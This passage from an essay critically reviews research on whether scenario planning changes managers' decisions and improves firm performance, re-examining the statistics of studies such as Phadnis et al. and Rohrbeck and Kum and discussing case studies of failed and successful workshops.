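Random variation can't explain why judgements tended to move towards what suited the scenario, but the effect was modest. If the verdicts had made no difference, about 66 of the 132 changes in the first two rows would have gone the expected way. In fact 87 did, which is 21 more, out of 404 judgements. Over half of all the changes concerned investments that were neither useful nor wasteful, and these split almost evenly. Some of these experts may have found good reasons in the scenario that pointed in different directions, but we would also see this pattern if they had simply answered slightly differently the second time.

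The experts who gave the verdicts also made the judgements that the verdicts were supposed to explain. Suppose a shipping executive persuades her group that the port needs a rail link. The group will give the link many points and then recommend it in the questionnaire, regardless of how the brochure described 2037. Independent judges could have avoided this problem by reading each scenario and rating the investments in advance.

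The statistics are also less certain than they appear. Phadnis and colleagues report a probability of less than 0.001 for each of the first two rows, but a simple test on the published counts gives roughly 0.01. The two results together would still be very unlikely to arise by chance if the judgements were independent. They probably were not, because each expert supplied up to 15 judgements and experts in the same group had spent the morning talking to one another.

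Even if the scenarios did cause the shift, that isn't entirely a good result. Two executives with the same knowledge could have ended the morning giving different advice about the same harbour because they had received different brochures. Everyone saw all the scenarios in the afternoon, which was supposed to correct this. If a company shows its managers only one vivid scenario, their judgement will probably lean towards it, and someone who wants a particular project approved could exploit that.

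Phadnis and colleagues also conclude that scenarios are less likely to change the judgements people hold most confidently. After the morning session in Washington, experts had changed 36 percent of the judgements they had been most certain about, against 73 percent of the rest. At the port the figures were 37 and 76 percent. The scale may explain this difference. An expert who is already certain that the port should build a rail link can't become more certain, so she can only keep her answer or become less certain, while someone in the middle of the scale can move either way. If answers move up and down equally often, this alone would halve the share of changes among the most confident judgements, which is about what the researchers found. They mention this possibility, and also that people may dismiss scenarios that contradict their expectations.

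### Did the experts prefer more flexible investments?

The third workshop, at the US Department of Transportation, was about strategic flexibility. Twenty-seven experts considered 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings, ocean ports and highway corridors, and chose one of four ways to invest in each. The least flexible was to fund and build specific projects immediately. A more flexible option was to set money aside for particular regions without naming projects, and the most flexible was to allocate money only to a type of infrastructure.

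| Option | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4 (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

The shift is sizeable, and random variation wouldn't normally produce a net change in one direction. But the researchers analysed the 351 choices as if each came from a different person. An expert who likes to keep options open will probably do so for both ports and border crossings, so her 13 answers contain much less information than one answer each from 13 experts.

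A fairer test would use one number per expert. The average expert chose the least flexible option for 8.5 of the 13 types before the workshop and 6.5 afterwards. With 27 experts, that drop of 2 would be statistically significant unless the experts' individual changes had a standard deviation of more than about 5. Such a large spread is unlikely when the count can only run from 0 to 13, so the drop would probably be significant on this test too. A harder problem is that all 27 experts attended the same event and heard the same arguments, so as evidence about scenario workshops in general, they are closer to one observation than to 27.

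As in the studies of decision-making style, participants may also have given the answers they thought the organizers wanted, since the questionnaire pointed out how flexible each option was. Anonymity makes this less likely. But the experts could favour flexibility without facing any consequences, because they weren't accountable for their recommendations and wouldn't have to justify an open-ended delay to, say, a trucking company that wanted a bridge built.

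The literature relies heavily on this one workshop. Chermack and colleagues write that scenario planning "has been found to help leaders develop more flexible strategies", citing two articles that both describe the Future Freight Flows workshops. The field experiments had already appeared in Phadnis's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Influencing managerial cognition and decisions using scenarios for long-range planning*. The three publications therefore report only one test of flexibility.

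Careless preparation does not explain the modest results either. Phadnis and colleagues held a symposium, wrote 12 short draft scenarios, collected managers' comments and surveyed people in the freight business before settling on the final four. A company might benefit less if it writes its scenarios in an afternoon, or more if it uses scenarios every year. The researchers recommend studying the effect of such repeated use.

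### Can scenarios help people leave a failing strategy?

Companies that persist with a strategy have usually succeeded with it first. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied American airlines and trucking companies over ten years, before and after the government deregulated both industries. The more successful a company had been before deregulation, the more it stuck to its strategy afterward, and this persistence hurt its performance. In a laboratory study, they traced the harmful persistence to several causes: successful people were more satisfied with their past results, were more confident in their strategy and ability, set higher goals, and sought less information from critics.

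These are difficult things for a workshop to overcome. A scenario exercise might supply the missing criticism, for example by making the ferry managers hear from people who want a bridge. It would do little to reduce the managers' satisfaction, because a story about 2040 doesn't change the ten years of record profits that give them good reason to be pleased.

In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) tested whether scenarios help people change strategy. Players in a business simulation with several rounds had to switch strategies partway through to succeed. Those who imagined different futures for their industry, in an exercise called multiple scenario analysis, were more likely to believe in a new strategy and, as a result, to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if the player had done very well with the old strategy.

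Healey and Hodgkinson describe the effect as indirect, because it worked through the players' beliefs. Statisticians call this mediation. As an invented example, suppose the exercise raises belief in a new strategy by one point on a seven-point scale, and that among players with the same preparation, each extra point of belief goes with a 12-percentage-point higher chance of switching. The indirect effect is the product, 1 × 12, or 12 percentage points. If the exercise raised the belief of the most successful players by only a quarter of a point, their indirect effect would be 3 percentage points.

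The second step, from believing in a new strategy to switching to it, is less certain because researchers can randomly assign players to a scenario exercise but can't randomly assign the belief. A perceptive player might notice that the market has changed, and so both believe in the new strategy and switch to it, without the belief causing the switch. To test this step directly, researchers could give some players another reason to believe in the new strategy, such as a rival's good results, and see whether they switch just as often.

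Still, the explanation makes sense, because people rarely abandon a disappointing strategy until they have something to replace it. The ferry managers could spend a whole day learning that a bridge would ruin them and go on ordering large ships because nobody had offered them a believable alternative. If Healey and Hodgkinson are right, managers should spend part of the exercise working out what else the company could do, as well as imagining what might go wrong.

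Their second result is more discouraging, because the players who had done best with the old strategy resemble the managers scenario planning is meant to help. A company that has been failing for years has little need of a workshop to show it that it should change. This result is also harder to explain away than the persistent confidence of people at the port, where the scale limited how much their answers could change.

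Only players who changed strategy could succeed in the game, so the researchers could count a switch as a good decision. Transport experts' advice can't be scored this way because it has no known right answer. The game's main limitation is that it rewards switching, so the researchers can't tell whether the exercise helped players recognize when to switch or just made them more inclined to change strategy.

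The difference matters in a business whose old strategy still works. Suppose a company gains 30 million euros by switching if its strategy has stopped working, and loses 10 million if it hasn't. An exercise that makes managers 20 percentage points more likely to switch in either case is worth

0.2 × (30*q* − 10 × (1 − *q*)) million euros

on average, where *q* is the chance that the strategy has stopped working. The result is positive only if *q* is above 25 percent. In the simulation, *q* was effectively 100 percent. Audia and colleagues point out that in stable conditions persistence makes a company more efficient, improves quality and builds trust with outsiders. It also helps managers learn what causes what, which is difficult if they keep changing everything at once. A second version of the game, in which worrying news arrives but the old strategy remains the best, would show whether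 scenarios improve players' timing.

### Are the new choices better?

The closest test of this compared scenarios with forecasts. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, where catching more fish now could damage the stock later. According to *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023), an account of a talk by Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, 18 of the 79 possible policies had a relatively high expected value, which is the average result weighted by the probability of each future. Five of those 18 were also robust, meaning they performed well across a wide range of futures.

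An experiment randomly assigned participants to a computer display built around either scenarios or forecasts. The two groups looked through the policies in much the same way and found ones with a high expected value equally often. But the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. The forecast group was more likely to report imagining a single future and planning for it. Only the forecast display gave probabilities, which didn't appear to help.

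Parker's account supports a fairly strong claim. The scenario group chose safer policies and was no less likely to find one with a high expected value, so it seems to have given up little for the added safety. The researchers could calculate how each policy would perform and didn't have to rely on people's ratings of their own decisions. Since both groups used a computer tool to explore the same problem, a general benefit of structured thinking wouldn't explain the difference.

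Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, which describes the project, starts from the idea that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional, more adaptive options. The experiment didn't fully confirm this. Participants explored the options similarly with either display, so the scenarios seem to have affected which policy they picked but not how widely they looked. They were also working on a computer model of a fishery, with no shareholders, colleagues or fishermen to answer to.

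Robustness also differs from flexibility, so the studies support different claims. A sea wall high enough for any plausible flood is robust but hard to change. A low wall with foundations strong enough to support a higher one is flexible, but it could fail if a flood comes before anyone raises it.

| Study | Did choices change? | Did they become more flexible? | Did they become better? |
|---|---|---|---|
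| Phadnis and colleagues | Yes, but without a control group | Yes, in one workshop | Not tested |
| Healey and Hodgkinson | Yes, more players switched strategy | Not tested | Yes, in a game that rewarded switching |
| Gong and colleagues | Yes, compared with forecasts | Not tested | More robust, with high expected value found equally often |

The only study that tested flexibility used real experts but didn't measure whether they were right. The two studies that scored decisions used artificial tasks with good choices defined in advance. Scenarios can probably change choices and may sometimes improve them, but no study in the table shows experienced managers making better real decisions.

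Phadnis and colleagues suggest that researchers should also record the reasons people give for their choices. A port director might support a rail link before the workshop because she expects more imports, and afterwards because it would be useful even if imports fell. A count of changed choices would miss this change because her recommendation would be the same. But she would now have a better argument and know what might prove her wrong.

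### When does flexibility cost too much?

Flexible strategies usually require giving something up. Phadnis and colleagues say that a flexible choice may not be the best one for present conditions. In the ferry example, the small ship is insurance that is worth buying, on average, only when the chance of a bridge is above about 21 percent.

Competitors can make this insurance more expensive. Chermack and colleagues describe work by Han Smit and Thras Moraitis on the choice between waiting and committing early. A company that waits learns more, but one that commits can discourage rivals and may gain information that they don't have. Suppose that, if nobody builds a bridge, a second ferry company has a 40 percent chance of entering when it sees a small ship on order but will stay away when it sees a large one. If its entry would cost the first company 5 million euros, the small ship's average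 profit without a bridge falls by 2 million, from 6.5 to 4.5 million. The small ship then earns more on average than the large one only if the chance of a bridge exceeds about 35 percent. If that chance is 25 percent, taking the rival into account would lead managers to buy the large ship instead of the small one, provided they could survive the possible loss.

Scenarios can also lead a company to commit itself. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc. in 2001 because of a scenario called "Brave New World," which described a deregulated, globalized market. The purchase gave UPS more than 3,500 retail locations in the United States. The scenario may not deserve that much credit, but buying a chain of shops commits a company rather than keeping its options open. A researcher who judged exercises only by whether participants became more flexible would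 count this one as a failure.

The transport experts may also have had good reasons to want specific projects. In 2009 the American Society of Civil Engineers gave the country's roads a D, meaning poor and at risk. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that half of the choices may have remained inflexible because the experts thought the need was urgent. If the experts were right, some of the moves towards flexibility may have been mistakes, since money set aside for a region doesn't repair a road until somebody picks a project.

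Some methods require planners to weigh this trade-off directly. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes robust decision making, in which analysts propose a strategy, use a computer to find the groups of futures in which it would fail, and then weigh the cost of protecting against them. A scenario workshop could include a simpler version that attaches a price or a delay to each flexible option. Researchers could then vary the price at random and see whether participants stop choosing flexibility when it costs more than it is worth. If participants keep choosing it regardless of price, the workshop has made them prefer flexibility without helping them judge when it is worth paying for.

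## Do firms that look ahead systematically perform better?

If scenario planning leads to better choices, companies that use it should eventually perform better. The most striking figures come from *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018), which reports that well-prepared European firms were 33 percent more profitable than average and that their market value had grown 200 percent more. But the study measured corporate foresight, a wider set of practices for looking ahead that includes scenario planning. There is much less evidence on scenario planning itself.

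### What is known about scenario planning and profits?

Balarezo and Nielsen's review includes two studies of performance. One of them, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), found mixed results in two British industries. Phadnis and colleagues summarize the financial results as faster growth, higher return on capital and higher profitability among users of scenario planning, but Balarezo and Nielsen call the results "tenuous at best".

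Mixed results like these can easily arise by chance when researchers compare firms on many measures. If a study tests ten unrelated measures and scenario planning affects none of them, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant.

Phadnis and colleagues add that the study does not rule out reverse causality. Researchers could test for it by tracking whether many firms' profits rose after they started using scenarios. By 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning, so there were plenty of firms to study. But firms rarely publicize how they make strategy. An outsider can look up a company's profits for 1985 but not whether its managers wrote scenarios in 1980.

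In the other study in the review, Visser and Chermack (2009) interviewed managers at nine companies and found some evidence of a benefit, but they relied on the managers' own assessments.

### How Rohrbeck and Kum scored each firm

Rohrbeck and Kum addressed timing by measuring foresight first and profits seven years later. In autumn 2008 they invited 467 European multinationals with revenue above €100 million to fill in a questionnaire. Managers at 135 firms took part, and 83 gave complete and consistent answers. The researchers found 2015 profit figures for 70 of these firms. Only 42 of the 70 were publicly traded, so the market-value result covers 9 percent of the firms invited.

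Ten of the questions measured how much foresight a firm needed. Some were about complexity, such as the number of competitors, and others about volatility, such as how well managers could predict technological change. Another 35 questions measured the maturity of the firm's foresight in three areas:

- perceiving, or noticing changes outside the firm
- prospecting, or working out what the changes mean
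- probing, or trying out responses, for example with a prototype.

Managers answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and Rohrbeck and Kum converted the average for each area into a level. An average below 2 was level 1, from 2 to just under 3 was level 2, from 3 to just under 4 was level 3, and 4 or more was level 4. A firm's maturity was the lowest of its three foresight levels, because they assumed that a firm's foresight is only as strong as its weakest area. Its need was the higher of its levels for complexity and volatility. They then compared maturity with need.

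| Group | Maturity compared with need | Average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 16% |
| Neurotic | Higher | About 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level lower | About 10% |
| In danger | Two or three levels lower | About 9% |

Suppose a larger version of the ferry company averages 4.1 for perceiving, 3.2 for prospecting and 2.9 for probing. Its levels are 4, 3 and 2, so its maturity is 2. If its need is 3, it is vulnerable. An average of 2.9 across the 12 probing questions means the answers add up to 35. If one of the manager's answers had been a point higher, the total would have been 36 and the average 3.0. The company's maturity would then have been 3, making it vigilant.

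A firm in a simple, stable market can be vigilant even if it does little foresight. In 2008, 36 percent of the 83 firms were vigilant, but only 29 percent had a maturity of 3 or 4, so at least a fifth of the vigilant firms had a maturity of 1 or 2. The study therefore tests whether firms perform better with the right amount of foresight for their market, not whether more foresight is better.

### Where do the 33 and 200 percent come from?

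The vigilant firms' average profitability was 16 percent, which is 4 percentage points, or 33 percent, above an average of 12 percent. Rohrbeck and Kum call the 12 percent the industry average in their results and the sample average in their conclusion. It is probably the sample average, because the four groups' averages combine to about 12 percent if the 70 firms were divided among them roughly as the original 83 were. In that case the 12 percent includes the vigilant firms, and they led the other firms by about 6 percentage points.

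The 200 percent figure makes the difference sound larger than it is. The vigilant firms' market value grew by 75 percent between 2008 and 2015, against 25 percent for the whole sample, and the 50-point difference is 200 percent of 25. A vigilant firm worth €100 million in 2008 would have been worth €175 million in 2015, which is 40 percent more than the €125 million an average firm would have reached from the same start. The vigilant firm would have grown by 8.3 percent a year and the average firm by 3.2 percent.

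These averages also come from very few firms. At most 16 of the 42 firms could have been vigilant. With more, the overall average would have exceeded 25 percent, even if all the other firms had done as badly as the neurotic ones, which did worst on market value, shrinking by 6 percent. If there were 12 vigilant firms and one of them grew by 600 percent, the other 11 would have averaged only 27 percent, and that one firm would account for nearly all of the group's lead. A median, the growth of the firm in the middle, would be less sensitive to such a case.

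The mix of industries could also affect the profit figures. Rohrbeck and Kum measured profit before interest, tax and depreciation, and the firms they approached ranged from telecoms to retail. Telecoms firms tend to have high profits on this measure because it leaves out the cost of networks wearing out. If telecoms firms earned 35 percent and all other firms 10 percent, a group with 24 percent of its firms in telecoms would average 16 percent and a group with 8 percent would average 12 percent, even if no firm did better than its rivals.

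Rohrbeck and Kum argue that their measure controls for differences between industries because it compares each firm's foresight with what its environment demands. The measure adjusts for how much foresight a firm needs but not for how profitable its industry is. Their other main comparison accounts for industry profitability better because it ranks firms within their own industry.

### Could the difference be due to chance?

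Rohrbeck and Kum called the most profitable fifth of firms in each industry outperformers and the least profitable fifth underperformers. Of the outperformers in 2015, 63 percent had been vigilant in 2008, compared with 24 percent of the underperformers. The researchers treated any difference above 15 percent as significant and did not calculate how often a difference that large would occur by chance.

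The percentages would fit, for example, 10 vigilant firms among 16 outperformers and 4 among 17 underperformers. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 15 percentage points about a third of the time, so the researchers' rule is far too lenient. The actual gap of 39 points is stronger evidence. With these numbers, a standard test for small samples gives a probability of about 0.04 that chance would produce a gap at least this large, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But the probability would be 0.08 if one outperformer had narrowly missed being classed as vigilant, which can depend on a single answer from one manager, as the ferry example shows.

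The people who gave those answers also had some stake in the subject. They worked in areas such as innovation, market research and corporate foresight, so some were rating their own department. Rohrbeck had designed the maturity scale, and Kum worked at the consulting firm Deloitte, helping companies set up trend scouting and scenario analysis.

### Why were the better prepared firms doing worse in 2008?

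Rohrbeck and Kum also considered whether well-run companies might have both good foresight and good profits, without one causing the other. If so, the better prepared firms should already have been ahead in 2008, but the firms that outperformed that year were on average less well prepared than the underperformers.

To explain this, they cite a 2008 study by Chen, who found that firms spend more on research and development when they expect disappointing returns and less when they are doing well. By analogy, Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that successful firms saw no need to prepare for the future, which left them vulnerable to better prepared rivals. They conclude that the time lag is essential because a firm must notice a change, decide what to do and act before its profits can rise. They consider seven years long enough for this.

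The better prepared firms were earning less at the time, which is a reasonable reply to the objection that high profits pay for foresight. But it raises another problem, regression to the mean, because unusually weak firms tend to recover anyway. The problem is worst in the analysis of how firms moved between three performance groups: underperformers, average firms and outperformers. Of 20 vigilant firms, 8 (40 percent) moved up between 2008 and 2015, 11 stayed where they were and 1 moved down. Only 9 percent of the other firms moved up. However, these figures depend partly on where firms started, because outperformers can't move up and underperformers can't move down.

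In this invented example, foresight has no effect. Over seven years, half of the underperformers recover to average and half of the outperformers fall back to average. A sixth of the average firms move up, and another sixth move down.

| | 30 vigilant firms | 70 other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Underperformers at the start | 12 | 8 |
| Average at the start | 15 | 45 |
| Outperformers at the start | 3 | 17 |
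| Expected to move up | 8.5 (28%) | 11.5 (16%) |
| Expected to move down | 4 (13%) | 16 (23%) |

On these assumptions, the vigilant firms seem more likely to move up and less likely to move down only because more of them started at the bottom. They are 12 percentage points more likely to move up, compared with 31 points in the real data, so regression to the mean would explain a little over a third of the observed difference.

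Regression to the mean doesn't so easily explain why vigilant firms were overrepresented among the outperformers by 2015, because it normally brings weak firms back towards the average, not past it. It could explain this if the vigilant firms were usually strong but were having a bad year, which is plausible because the survey took place during the financial crisis. Profits from 2003 to 2007 would show whether these firms had been strong before. Rohrbeck and Kum recommend that future studies control for past performance.

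The crisis could also have distorted how firms were grouped. Several of the questions used to score need were about how strongly financial markets, the world economy and recent changes affected the firm, so a firm badly exposed to the crisis would tend to get a high need score, which made it harder to be classed as vigilant. Only 2 percent of the firms had a maturity of 4, so nearly every firm with a need of 4 must have been classed as vulnerable or in danger. Such firms might have done badly in the following years because of the crisis, whatever their foresight.

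The researchers also looked for signs of how foresight had helped. They compared ten vigilant firms that rose or stayed at the top with five poorly prepared firms that fell or stayed at the bottom. One of the vigilant firms was a car manufacturer whose scouts studied young customers' tastes and whose new models then sold well to younger drivers. These cases make the explanation more believable, but the researchers chose them because they fitted the prediction. To test the explanation, they would also need to study the vigilant firm that fell and the poorly prepared firms that rose. They acknowledge that the cases can't prove what caused the results.

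Researchers could test the time lag more directly using profits from the years in between. If foresight takes years to raise profits, the vigilant firms' position should have improved gradually. If they had already caught up by 2010, recovery from a bad year would be a better explanation.

### Does planning in general go with better results?

Much more evidence exists on strategic planning, in which an organization analyses itself and its surroundings, sets goals and decides how to reach them. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If planning and performance both follow a bell curve, about 57 percent of organizations that plan more than average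 also perform better than average, compared with 43 percent of those that plan less.

In most of these studies, the same survey measured both planning and performance. A manager who is pleased with her organization might rate both highly, which would create a correlation even if planning made no difference. Studies that used more than one source of data found correlations about 0.16 lower, after adjusting for other differences between the studies. The correlation between planning and performance was strongest when researchers measured performance by whether organizations achieved their goals, and much weaker when they measured it by efficiency.

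The estimates of George and colleagues suggest that a study of profits at private American firms would find a correlation of about 0.11 with formal planning. The estimated correlation is 0.417 when a single survey measures both planning and goal achievement. Measuring financial performance instead lowers it by 0.141, and using several data sources lowers it by another 0.164. At a correlation of 0.11, 54 percent of the firms that plan more than the typical firm would have better-than-typical results, compared with 46 percent of those that plan less. The adjustment for financial performance is uncertain, so the true correlation could be higher or lower.

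A study needs about 650 firms to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11. An older review, *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, combined 29 samples with an average of about 86 organizations each (2,496 in total). A study of 86 firms would miss a true correlation of 0.11 about five times in six, which helps explain why individual studies have disagreed for decades. Some of the studies in the review found significant benefits, while others found none or even small negative effects.

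Journals may also have published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. George and colleagues used two statistical tests for this bias, and only one detected it. They conclude that readers shouldn't ignore the possibility.

Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2023), in *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, combined 183 samples, including 84 that earlier meta-analyses had not covered. They corrected for measurement errors, which usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. They found that planning and performance are correlated and that the correlation has been stable over time. It was stronger in larger firms, in manufacturing and in highly uncertain environments, although the results depended on how the studies measured planning and performance.

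The finding about uncertainty is encouraging for scenario planning because critics have long argued that formal planning makes organizations too rigid to cope with change. Hamann and colleagues tell managers who doubt whether planning is still fruitful in turbulent times, "Yes, it is." But their evidence is a correlation. Pooling 183 samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show that planning raises profits.

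### What do these results say about scenarios?

Even if foresight raises profits, scenarios may not be the reason. Rohrbeck and Kum list scenario analysis as one of several prospecting practices, along with drawing analogies and working backwards from a desired future. Five of their 35 questions about foresight are about methods, but only in general terms, such as whether the methods help people inside the firm communicate. None of the 35 mentions scenarios, so a firm could get top marks without ever writing one.

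A firm with excellent scenarios could also get a poor score. If the ferry company averaged 5 for prospecting but 1.5 for probing, its maturity would be 1. The practices listed for the ten successful vigilant firms included scouting teams, customer workshops and partnerships with start-ups, but not scenarios. Some of these firms may have used scenarios, but the study gives no reason to credit their success to scenarios rather than to, say, scouting teams.

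If scenarios helped at all, they probably accounted for only a small part of the 6-percentage-point gap in profitability between vigilant firms and other firms. Suppose 60 percent of vigilant firms used scenarios and 30 percent of other firms did. To produce the whole gap, scenarios would have to add 20 percentage points to the profitability of each firm that used them, which is more than the vigilant firms' average profitability of 16 percent.

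Research on strategic planning is even less informative about scenarios, because a firm can plan carefully around a single forecast. Shell's computer-driven planning system, which scenarios later replaced, could have counted as strategic planning in these studies. The closest George and colleagues come to scenario planning is comprehensiveness, or considering many options before making a decision. Comprehensiveness was linked to performance about as strongly as formal planning was, but a company can compare ten strategies while assuming that only one future is possible.

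George and colleagues also found that involving a wide range of people in planning had a significantly weaker link with performance than formal planning did. This suggests that inviting more people to a scenario workshop won't necessarily produce better results, although broad participation may have benefits that performance measures don't capture.

Researchers could survey firms about whether they use scenarios, when they started and which decisions they used them for. They could then compare scenario users with firms in the same industry that have similar past profits and similar scores on their other foresight practices. Some selection effect could remain, because firms would still have chosen whether to use scenarios, but researchers would no longer attribute the benefits of scouts and start-up partnerships to scenarios.

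## Why do some exercises change strategy while others are ignored?

Researchers can't learn from surveys of firms why one company reorganizes after a scenario exercise while another files the scenarios away. They have to follow individual exercises, and most published accounts describe successful ones. In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) described an exercise they ran themselves that failed.

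### A failed exercise at Beta Co

Their client, which they call Beta Co, was a large company whose main product was likely to become obsolete. Before the workshops, they interviewed its nine senior managers about the company's history, the decisions ahead, and what good and bad futures would look like. The managers knew they had a problem. One said the company would be gone in ten years if it didn't change. But an attempt to enter a new business had gone badly, and another manager called the team "talented amateurs" in the fields it might move into.

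All nine then took part in the scenario exercise. They concluded that new technology would eventually replace their product whatever else happened. None of the alternative strategies they devised was robust across the scenarios, so the company was left with its existing strategy.

Hodgkinson and Wright explain this with a theory of stressful decisions that the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in 1977. In this theory, a manager's reaction depends on four questions. Is it risky to carry on? Is it risky to change? Is there any hope of finding something better? Is there time to look for it? She searches carefully only if she can answer yes, or at least maybe, to all four. If both courses look risky and she sees no hope of a better one, she protects herself by not facing the decision. Janis and Mann call this defensive avoidance, and Hodgkinson and Wright found all three forms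 of it in the interviews:

- Bolstering means talking up the current strategy. One manager, hired partly to help Beta Co diversify, said it might not need to if it came to dominate its existing market.
- Procrastination means putting the decision off. Another manager saw "no real rush to adapt".
- Buck-passing means leaving the decision to someone else. A third manager said it belonged to the board.

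In *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, O'Keefe and Wright say the chief executive in the earlier case made matters worse. By their summary, she had a strong need for control, and the exercise undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future.

The interviews give this explanation some support. One manager called diversification "crucial now" but also thought the business would probably still be fine in ten years without it. People avoiding a painful thought might well talk like this, but the remarks also have ordinary explanations. Entering a new industry may really have been the board's decision, and the urgency depended on when the new technology would arrive, which nobody knew.

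The facilitators may also have contributed to the failure. *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* cites research by Richard Whittington and others on the importance of adapting strategy workshops skilfully to the situation. At Beta Co, the facilitators pressed a worried team to look harder at a threat it already understood. O'Keefe and Wright answer doubts about the method by saying that it has prompted a rethink in "very many" other companies, but a method that suits most companies may still have been wrong for this one. Hodgkinson and Wright, who blame the failure on their clients' psychology, are also judging their own work as facilitators, though they deserve credit for publishing the case.

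### A success at a whisky bottler

George Wright, Kees van der Heijden and three others later compared the Beta Co exercise with one that had worked. Their article, *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, describes CBC Co, which bottled whisky in Glasgow for its parent group and for other brands. Its managers wanted to bottle 25 percent more and considered their flexibility in meeting customers' orders a great strength.

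At the first workshop, the managers discussed what they had said in their interviews. At the second, an outsider questioned how the company made its money. The managers realized that the company was bearing other companies' risks by paying for large stocks of empty bottles and labels and rearranging production whenever a customer ordered late. At the third, they built scenarios and considered, among other things, how powerful distributors might become. They then proposed to the group's board that CBC manage the whole group's supply chain. Eighteen months after the exercise, a director said CBC had taken on this role.

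This is better evidence than a questionnaire about learning, because the company did something specific that its managers had not been planning. But scenarios may not have been the main cause. The managers expressed much of their surprise at the second workshop, before they had built any scenarios. One said that the idea of creating value for customers had "blown away" ten years of experience. A good outside speaker might have been enough to prompt the same change.

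It is also unclear how much the company gained. Wright and colleagues report no change in profits. They say the new role seems likely to help CBC survive in the futures its managers described, but those managers could have described the wrong futures.

### Can interviews predict which exercises will work?

Wright and colleagues think the difference between the two companies was already visible in the interviews. They sorted the managers' remarks using Janis and Mann's theory and compared the results with those from Beta Co.

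| What the remark suggested | Beta Co | CBC Co |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on is risky | 12% | 23% |
| Carrying on is not risky | 0% | 40% |
| Changing strategy is risky | 10% | 0% |
| There is no realistic hope of a better strategy | 16% | 1% |
| Procrastination | 16% | 2% |
| Buck-passing | 6% | 7% |
| Bolstering | 11% | 4% |

The three forms of avoidance make up 33 percent of the remarks at Beta Co and 13 percent at CBC. Wright and colleagues conclude that facilitators can use such interviews to judge, "with reasonable confidence", whether an organization is receptive.

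The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Buck-passing was no rarer at the successful company. CBC's percentages come from 84 remarks, only about ten of which showed any form of avoidance, and the sorting is often debatable. For example, when one manager recalled that the group had bought a food company in the 1970s and regretted it, the researchers counted this as bolstering. When another admitted that nobody was sure why the bottling lines weren't more efficient, the researchers counted this as a sign that he saw no serious risk in carrying on. They also list one remark twice under the same heading. Two assistants looked for remarks the researchers had missed but didn't sort any, and the researchers seem to have known how both exercises had ended.

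Even if the interview score rated the successful company as more receptive, that would be weak evidence, because with only two companies a worthless score would do so half the time. With three successes and three failures, a worthless score would rank all the successes above all the failures only one time in 20, and with five of each, one time in 252. A facilitator could test the method by writing down a prediction after each set of interviews, before the first workshop, and publishing the full list later.

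Beta Co shows that an exercise can fail even when the whole senior team takes part, and CBC shows that one can precede a major reorganization. Two cases can only suggest an explanation worth testing, which is all Wright and colleagues claim near the end of their article. They acknowledge that the two companies probably differed in leadership, team structure and power over their surroundings, any of which could explain the results.

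Their advice on timing is also hard to follow. They say the best time for an exercise, in theory, is after managers have recognized a serious threat but before they start avoiding it. Yet they say CBC's managers had not recognized a dilemma. If it is better to run the exercise before managers recognize one, facilitators should look for companies that don't yet think they need help. In Healey and Hodgkinson's experiment, however, the exercise helped least when players had done very well with the old strategy.

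### When the chief executive has already decided

O'Keefe and Wright describe another failure at a company they call Alpha-a, which made electronic engine control units. In early 2005, its parent company wanted to raise more than $34 million to increase output from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000. The prospectus forecast that Alpha-a would control 87 percent of the world market for its specialized units, though the business hadn't covered its costs since its parent company bought it in 1998.

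Meanwhile, the biggest customer kept changing its forecasts. It first expected to need 5,000 units a month, so Alpha-a planned for a capacity of 75,000 a year, including 15,000 for other customers and unexpected demand. By August the customer's forecasts had fallen as low as 2,700 a month. With the same allowance of 15,000, Alpha-a would have needed a capacity of only 47,400 a year, less than the smallest expansion under discussion, which was 55,000.

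The facilitators interviewed six directors and sent them a 22-page report of anonymous quotations. All the directors except the chief executive recognized that the expansion was very risky. After the directors received the report, the exercise stalled and key members of the team withdrew. O'Keefe and Wright conclude that the chief executive's ambitions prevailed.

The exercise met several conditions that facilitators usually ask for. The directors had a specific decision to make and the authority to make it, and they agreed to recorded interviews. However, the company had already decided to expand, and the question was how far. The exercise broke down so early that it is better evidence about the power of chief executives than about the persuasiveness of scenarios.

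Alpha-a also shows a weakness of scoring a team's remarks together. Suppose six directors make 20 remarks each. Five of them express doubts about the strategy in half of their remarks, and the sixth, the chief executive, expresses none. Doubts would appear in 42 percent of remarks, and the company would look ready to reconsider, even though the one person who could stop the expansion had no doubts. Interviews may be more useful for finding such a person than for calculating an average.

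### Did the rejected scenarios change NASA?

The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center also rejected the scenarios prepared for them, but Steven González and Loizos Heracleous (2026), whose study Chermack and colleagues summarize, believe that the scenarios eventually influenced the centre. NASA's planners had chosen a scenario team from outside the centre's leadership, made up of people known for challenging assumptions. The team described futures in which the centre became an "integrator" of other organizations' work, concentrated on managing programmes, or concentrated on excellent operations.

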